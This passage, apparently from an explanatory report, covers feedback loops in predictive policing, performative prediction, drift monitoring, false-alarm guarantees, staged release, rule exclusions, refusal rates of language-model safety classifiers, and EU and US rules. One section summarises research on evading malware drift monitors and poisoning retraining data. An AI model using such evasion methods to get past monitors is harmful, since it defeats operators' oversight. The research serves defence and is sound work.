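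If two districts have different crime rates, the urn model eventually sends every patrol to the one with more crime, however small the difference. This happens even if patrols find crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, but it can take a very long time. Starting from 100 records for each district, the average path would need trillions of records before the second district got 90% of patrols. The imbalance grows faster if the system stops using old records, as PredPol does.

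Crimes reported by residents weaken the feedback loop because they enter the records regardless of where the police patrol. If these reports reflect crime accurately and count as much as patrol findings, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the 11% district 53.6% of patrols, close to its fair share of 52.4%.

The researchers also propose that the system discard some of the incidents police find, with a larger share discarded in districts they visit more often. In the first week of the example, it would discard 60% of North's 30 new records and 40% of South's 20, leaving 12 in each. With this correction, their simulations of PredPol settled around the true crime rates. The correction assumes that police find crime in proportion to how much there is, which may not hold if officers treat similar behaviour differently in different neighbourhoods.

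#### Evidence from real policing

These results come from simulations. Oakland's police rejected predictive policing, Motherboard reported, so nobody acted on the predictions that Lum and Isaac studied. Drug crime is also especially prone to feedback, since police usually have to find it themselves, whereas burglary victims often report the crime.

Few independent researchers have tested the software, because its makers have not released their raw data. The Markup (2021) analysed actual PredPol predictions and found that they disproportionately targeted Black, Latino and low-income neighbourhoods. PredPol has replied to such criticism by saying that its algorithm uses no racial data and that this rules out the civil rights violations seen with other systems. But leaving race out of the data does not remove its influence on where police recorded past incidents. Still, uneven targeting does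 not prove a feedback loop, because crime or residents' reports of it could also be uneven.

In a controlled experiment with patrols at predicted hot spots of serious violent crime, the feared excess of arrests of racial minorities did not occur during the study period. This is evidence against one harmful outcome, but a short experiment may miss a feedback loop that develops over years.

Trials of whether the software reduces crime have had mixed results. The R Street Institute notes that a 2015 study found a modest reduction, but several of the researchers had a financial stake in PredPol. A randomised evaluation of a different model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful fall in property crime. A direct test for feedback would compare police records over time with a measure of crime that does not depend on patrols, such as a victim survey.

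### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave a general account of such feedback. A prediction is performative if acting on it influences the predicted outcome. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The framework also covers people who change their features to get a better score, as spammers do. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) uses the term "outcome performativity" for cases where predictions affect the outcomes but not the features.

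Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. Each round of retraining chooses the model with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = argmin over θ of E[loss(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from D(θₜ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining on its own data returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model when

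ε < γ / β.

Here ε limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model. The loss must curve upwards by at least γ around its minimum, and β limits how fast its gradient can change. Repeated retraining therefore converges if the data shift little enough in response to changes in the model. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of later work, describes similar results for several models retrained at once and for models trained partly on a small enough amount of generated data.

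When a model's predictions change outcomes too much, retraining may never produce a stable model. If patrols prevented all crime wherever a model predicted it, and crime returned when they left, each new model would reverse the last one's predictions.

The two-district example lies exactly on the boundary. If North gets 60% of patrols, 60% of the new records come from there, so retraining on those records leaves the split unchanged. The same is true of any other split. If residents' reports count equally, North's share falls from 60% to 53%, then 51%, and approaches the correct 50%.

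A model can still do harm once retraining no longer changes it. Adapting an example from Perdomo and colleagues, imagine that, without the bank's influence, 70% of its riskier applicants and 30% of its safer ones would default. The bank's response to its prediction for each group moves that group's default rate further from 50%, by a quarter of the gap between the prediction and 50%. Predicting 70% for the riskier group therefore raises its actual rate to 75%. Retraining raises the prediction to 75%, which raises the rate again, until both settle at 76.7%. The final prediction is exactly right, but the bank's response has added 6.7 percentage points to the group's default rate.

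Choosing the model with the lowest error on the data it produces would make matters worse. That model predicts a 90% chance of default for the riskier group, and 80% of them then default. Its average squared error is 0.170, lower than the stable model's 0.179, because pushing people towards default makes their behaviour easier to predict.

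## Methods and rules for monitoring and limiting side effects

Amsterdam's officials measured their welfare model's errors during a pilot, found that it wrongly flagged more women than men, and limited the harm by ending the pilot. Most operators also need a way to notice when a detector starts to do harm, and a limit on how much harm it can do before anyone notices.

### What a drift monitor can see

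A drift monitor is a program that compares a detector's recent inputs, scores or errors with older ones and warns the operator when they differ.

| What the monitor compares | Needs labels? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | No | Changes in what counts as a target |
| Scores | No | Whether higher scores mean more targets or more mistakes |
| Errors | Yes | Recent failures, and misses that nobody has found |

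An input monitor cannot detect when doctors start giving a different diagnosis for the same kind of X-ray. It can also raise alarms about harmless changes. Even when nothing has changed, a monitor that tests each of the 2,568 numbers describing a Windows program, with a 1% chance of a false alarm per test, will raise about 26 false alarms every time it runs.

Scores are easier to monitor because there is only one per input. A common measure is the population stability index, which sorts scores into bands and adds up

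(*c* − *r*) × ln(*c* / *r*)

over the bands, where *r* is the band's share of the older scores and *c* its share of the recent ones. Suppose 10% of inputs used to score in the top band and 20% do now. With two bands, the index is 0.1 × ln 2 + (−0.1) × ln(0.8/0.9), or about 0.08. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.1 is negligible, yet the number of alarms may have doubled.

Tests based on a detector's errors are the most direct measure of what the operator cares about. Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, mention two classic tests, one tracking how often the model errs and the other how far apart its errors are. Both need correct labels, which may arrive months late. A fall in sensitivity is also hard to detect when targets are rare. If 0.1% of files are malicious and an operator labels 10,000 random files, about ten will be malicious.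 A fall in sensitivity from 95% to 80% would raise the expected number of misses from 0.5 to 2, but a detector still at 95% would miss two or more of the ten about 9% of the time.

### Limiting false drift alarms

A daily drift test with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time has a 97% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.99³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.97). Staff may then learn to ignore the drift monitor, as they ignore the detector. A sequential test avoids this by limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole period instead of at each check.

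Suppose a detector normally flags 1% of inputs and the operator wants to know if that share rises to 2%. The operator starts a tally at 1. Each flagged input multiplies the tally by 2, because a flag is twice as likely at the higher rate. Each unflagged input multiplies it by 0.98/0.99. If the share is still 1%, the average multiplier is

0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98 / 0.99) = 1,

so the tally does not grow on average. The operator raises a drift alarm when the tally reaches 100.

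Without drift, the chance that the tally ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. If it were higher, an operator who always stopped at 100 would end with an average tally above 1, which is impossible because the tally starts at 1 and no step raises its average. Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939. If the share rises to 2%, the tally reaches 100 after roughly 1,200 inputs.

The tally shrinks while nothing is wrong, which delays detection if the rate later rises. After 10,000 ordinary inputs, it is typically so small that it needs about 8,000 inputs at the higher rate to get back to 1. The usual remedy, CUSUM, resets the tally to 1 whenever it falls below 1. A false alarm will then happen eventually, but the average number of inputs before one is at least the alarm level. With an alarm level of 1,000,000, the test still detects a doubling of the rate after about 3,500 inputs. A large mail server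 receives that many files in minutes, while a hospital that admits 100 patients a day would need five weeks.

The calculation assumes that the operator knows the normal share and that inputs are independent. But emails from one spam campaign arrive together, so a short burst could set off the alarm. The proof covers only false alarms. It would take a field study to learn whether operators with such a monitor repair their detectors sooner.

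### Attacks on drift monitors

A monitor may also detect attacks, because altered files can look unusual. Two sets of experiments published in 2026 tested whether an attacker could fool a malware classifier without triggering the monitor.

Acharya and Zhang monitored the scores of a neural network that classifies Windows programs. Their attacker knew the model fully and altered the numbers that represent each malicious program.

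| Changes allowed | Malware the network passed as harmless | Average stability index |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.1% | 0.10 |
| Medium | 22.4% | 0.33 |
| Large | 72.0% | 0.51 |
| Large, with a penalty for differing from the original | 52.7% | 0.38 |

In a separate test with even smaller changes, the index stayed below 0.01 and the network again let through about 3% of the malware. That figure includes malware the network would have missed without an attack, so the least conspicuous attacks may have achieved almost nothing. In this experiment, attackers could not be both effective and inconspicuous.

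A real monitor would probably do worse. Acharya and Zhang compared altered malware only with unaltered malware, whereas an operator monitors the scores of all files together. If 0.1% of files are malicious, even an attack that changed every malicious file's score could change only 0.1% of all scores. However, a real attacker would know less about the model and would have to produce a working program.

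In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) gave their attacker only a tenth of the training data to build substitute models. They tested monitors that evaluate each file separately and send the 500 most unusual to analysts. An attack succeeded only if the classifier labeled the malware benign and the monitor did not send it to analysts.

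The classifier alone missed 71% to 100% of the altered malware. Larger changes generally made the malware more likely to evade the classifier, but could make it less likely to evade both the classifier and a monitor called CADE. CADE measures how far a file is from typical members of each known class, and heavily altered malware resembled neither class. The other monitor, Transcendent, relies on distance from a decision boundary, so it could still treat a strange file as typical if the file was far from the boundary.

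The researchers also tested poisoning, in which the attacker gets altered harmless files into the data used for retraining. The files are correctly labeled, but the model learns to associate the alteration with harmless files. The classifier alone then let through 74% to 100% of malware carrying the same alteration. Adding more poisoned files could again make the attack less successful against the classifier and monitor combined, because the retrained monitor began to separate those files from ordinary harmless ones.

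A second model with a different design can therefore make an attack harder, but is not guaranteed to. The protection also depended on having enough staff to inspect 500 files, which equalled 8% of one month's collection and 12% of the other's. No company could inspect that share of a million files a day.

### A guaranteed limit on false alarms

An operator can limit false alarms before a detector goes into use, without assuming anything about how the model works. The operator runs the detector on *n* harmless cases not used in training, notes the highest score, and then flags only inputs that score higher.

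To see what this guarantees, choose a limit *a*, such as 1%, and imagine the score that exactly a share *a* of all harmless inputs exceed. The detector's true false-positive rate is above *a* only if the operator's threshold is below that score. This happens only if all *n* held-out cases scored below it. Each case does so with probability 1 − *a*, so for independent cases the chance is

(1 − *a*)ⁿ.

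If the true rate of side effects were 1%, the chance of finding none in 299 cases would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%. So an operator who finds none can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 1%. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 cases.

The method is cautious, with a true false-positive rate that averages 1 in 300 for 299 cases, a third of the limit. The detector therefore misses some targets that a lower threshold would catch, and one harmless case with an unusually high score can make it miss many more. An operator with more data can use the second-highest score as the threshold instead, which needs 473 cases for the same 95% confidence.

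The guarantee does not cover sensitivity, so a model that gives random scores also satisfies it, even though it catches almost nothing. A low false-positive rate can still produce many false alarms when almost all inputs are harmless.

The limit also applies to the average over all harmless inputs, so one group can exceed it while another stays far below it. For example, the sepsis threshold at the Tufts hospitals wrongly flagged a far larger share of older patients than of younger ones. A hospital that wants the guarantee for each age group needs 299 suitable patients from each group.

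Above all, future inputs must resemble the held-out ones. For example, a rejection limit that Kaya and colleagues set using sandbox data did not hold on customers' machines. An operator can renew the guarantee with recent harmless cases, but somebody has to confirm that the cases are harmless.

### Leaving doubtful cases to people

A detector can also abstain, which means passing an input to a person instead of deciding. The cost rule for thresholds extends to this choice. Let a review cost *r*, and suppose the reviewer is always right. For an input with probability *p* of being a target, review is the cheapest option when

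*r* / c_FN < *p* < 1 − *r* / c_FP.

If a false alarm has a loss of 1, a miss 50 and a review 0.2, people should review every case with a 0.4% to 80% probability of being positive. That range may contain far more cases than the staff can handle, and tired reviewers make mistakes, which increases the average loss per review.

Abstention improved one of the Android malware detectors that Pendlebury and colleagues tested but made another worse. Reviewers also make errors of their own, as ShotSpotter's staff did when they dismissed real shootings. They need information the model lacks, because a reviewer who sees only the score can do little except agree with it or guess.

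Software can screen alerts before analysts see them, but few researchers have tested this in working security centres. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 87 core studies of such systems and finds that only a small subset had field evidence. Most of the others relied on public benchmarks, simulations or limited data.

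### Silent trials and staged release

In a silent trial, the detector scores real cases but staff do not see the results. The operator learns how accurate the detector is on local data without disrupting anyone's work, and the alarms cannot change the outcomes used to judge its accuracy. Tufts tested version 2 of Epic's sepsis model this way.

A silent trial is harder once people rely on a detector. At the four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, only version 1 could run silently, scoring patients in the background after version 2 took over the alerts. The researchers recommend that every hospital validate the model on its own patients because performance varied so much between sites.

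A silent trial cannot show whether staff will ignore a detector's alarms or act on them wrongly, because nobody responds to the alarms during the trial. A staged release tests this on a small scale. The operator switches the detector on for one ward or 1% of traffic, checks the results and then expands. This also limits the harm from a faulty update. If an update raised a malware detector's false-positive rate from 1% to 5%, a mail server that handles a million files a day would produce about 40,000 extra false alarms on the first day of a full release, but about 400 if the update covered only 1% of files.

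A small first stage will miss rare harms. By the earlier formula, an operator needs about 30,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 cases. Amsterdam's pilot, for example, was too small to establish how biased the model was.

### Silencing repeated alerts

The researchers at the four health systems simulated a rule that suppresses further alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first. The rule greatly reduced the total number of alerts, but most of those that remained were still false.

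Silencing alerts can also hide a real emergency. Suppose a nurse correctly dismisses an alert at noon and the patient develops an infection at three. The model would send no alert until eight. At Emory, the typical correct alert came 1.9 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, so an eight-hour silence could cover the whole useful period. A hospital could let a sharp rise in the score end the silence early, though this would add some alerts. The simulation did not measure how staff would respond or whether patients would do better.

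### Exclusions that nobody removes

Security teams often deal with a recurring false alarm by adding an exclusion, an instruction not to raise an alarm in that circumstance. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) studied what happens to exclusions afterwards, using nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations use. People write these rules by hand, so the study does not cover learned detectors, but operators can put similar exceptions around a learned model.

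One rule for detecting attackers who disable scheduled security tasks raised an alarm at every upgrade of Microsoft's antivirus software. The maintainer fixed this by excluding changes made by the computer's own account. The exclusion was sensible, but the rule contains no date or condition for reviewing it.

Over the nine years, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years, and maintainers removed most of the others within a year of adding them. The average rule had fewer than 0.1 net exclusions in the early years and about 0.57 by 2026, so the growth in exclusions was not only due to an increase in the number of rules.

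Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions last because analysts usually review a rule when it raises an alarm, and an exclusion prevents that alarm. Maintainers also did not seem to prioritise the riskiest cases. Exclusions on rules that were the collection's only defence against a technique lasted about as long as exclusions on other rules. However, only 71 exclusions were in the first group, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

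An old exclusion may be harmless. The study did not count missed attacks, and the software that caused the false alarms may still be running. But 64.1% of the exclusions based on file locations or names would also apply to a program without special privileges, so an attacker might be able to meet their conditions. The researchers recommend reviewing the broadest of these first, about 12% of the total, and leaving alone the narrow exclusions whose conditions only a privileged program can meet.

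Their counts come from an automatic test. One researcher checked a sample by hand and found that about 83% of the changes the test had identified as new exclusions really were new exclusions. No second person checked the labels.

If each exclusion had an expiry date, somebody would have to reconsider it. A team could also keep recording what the rule would have flagged, without alerting anyone, and inspect a sample every few months. The study did not test either remedy.

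### A limit on wrongful refusals

Companies that offer language models use detectors to block dangerous requests and answers. As a side effect, some harmless requests get refused, so developers now publish refusal rates alongside their safety results. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that its detectors increased refusals of real user traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. The company's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for a newer system, which needed one-fortieth of the computation of a simpler design used for comparison.

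In a million requests, a rate of 0.38% means 3,800 refusals and 0.05% means 500. Some of these refusals are correct, since some real requests are dangerous. The developer measured both rates itself, on its own traffic, and users in sensitive fields such as toxicology may be refused much more often than the average user. To guarantee a limit of 0.05% with the highest-score method, a developer would need about 6,000 requests known to be harmless.

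### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that help decide who receives public benefits, that watch for cheating in exams, or that serve as safety parts of regulated products such as medical devices. Ordinary malware and spam filters generally fall outside this group. For high-risk systems, the Act requires the following:

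- **Robustness.** Article 15 requires suitable accuracy and protection against errors, poisoned training data and adversarial inputs. Developers of systems that keep learning in use must also reduce the risk of feedback loops.
- **Human oversight.** Under Article 14, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also know about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.
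- **Monitoring after sale.** Article 72 makes providers collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life.
- **Incident reports.** Article 73 gives providers at most 15 days to report a serious incident to the authorities, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for the most widespread cases.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of these duties.

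| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | General start date of the Act |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for official guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for listed uses, such as public benefits and education |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

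In practice, the duties to monitor systems and report incidents appear to start in December 2027 at the earliest. The articles that set out these duties were not postponed, but they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems were postponed. The amendment also replaced a planned binding template for monitoring plans with a voluntary one. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that providers must still have a monitoring system and a plan.

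Systems on the market before the rules' start date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, except for those intended for public authorities. As a side effect, the exemption could discourage companies from redesigning ageing detectors to cope with drift, because they may lose it if they do.

Another amendment allows companies and agencies to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in the AI they use. This could help with audits like Amsterdam's, in which privacy law kept outside researchers from seeing individual records. But the companies and agencies are not allowed to share the data, so outside auditors would still depend on them.

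Lawmakers gave missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. By October 2026, only one of the requested standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, according to a timeline updated that month in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment mainly postponed the duties without fixing this. The duties have not started, so nobody can yet measure whether they reduce harm.

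### Medical AI in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including software, before sale. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which would discourage regular retraining. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. It can then make those changes without another review.

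A plan might allow a company to retrain a tumour detector on images from new scanners, provided that sensitivity does not fall below a stated level. This lets the company respond to drift, but someone has to notice it first. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA encourages manufacturers to monitor performance after sale, but FDA guidance is not binding.

Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused or contributed to, usually within 30 days. This rule works better for a pump that breaks than for a detector that misses a sick patient, because people might not connect the patient's death with the software.

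### The right to appeal

People can already contest some automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied in the EU since 2018. It restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect a person. When such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can demand human involvement and challenge the result. In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The restriction may therefore still apply when an employee approves whatever the model recommends.

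The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain about a removed post and bars larger platforms from deciding these complaints by automated means alone. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in many high-risk decisions. The United States has no comparable general right, and Orion Newby had to go to court to overturn Adelphi's finding that he had used AI.

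An appeal can correct a single mistake if the person who hears it looks at new evidence and is independent, unlike the official who heard Newby's. But appeals are a poor measure of a detector's errors. If a detector wrongly flags 1,000 people, 50 appeal and 40 win, the records show only 40 mistakes. To learn about the other 960, an operator has to check a random sample of flags, including those nobody contested.
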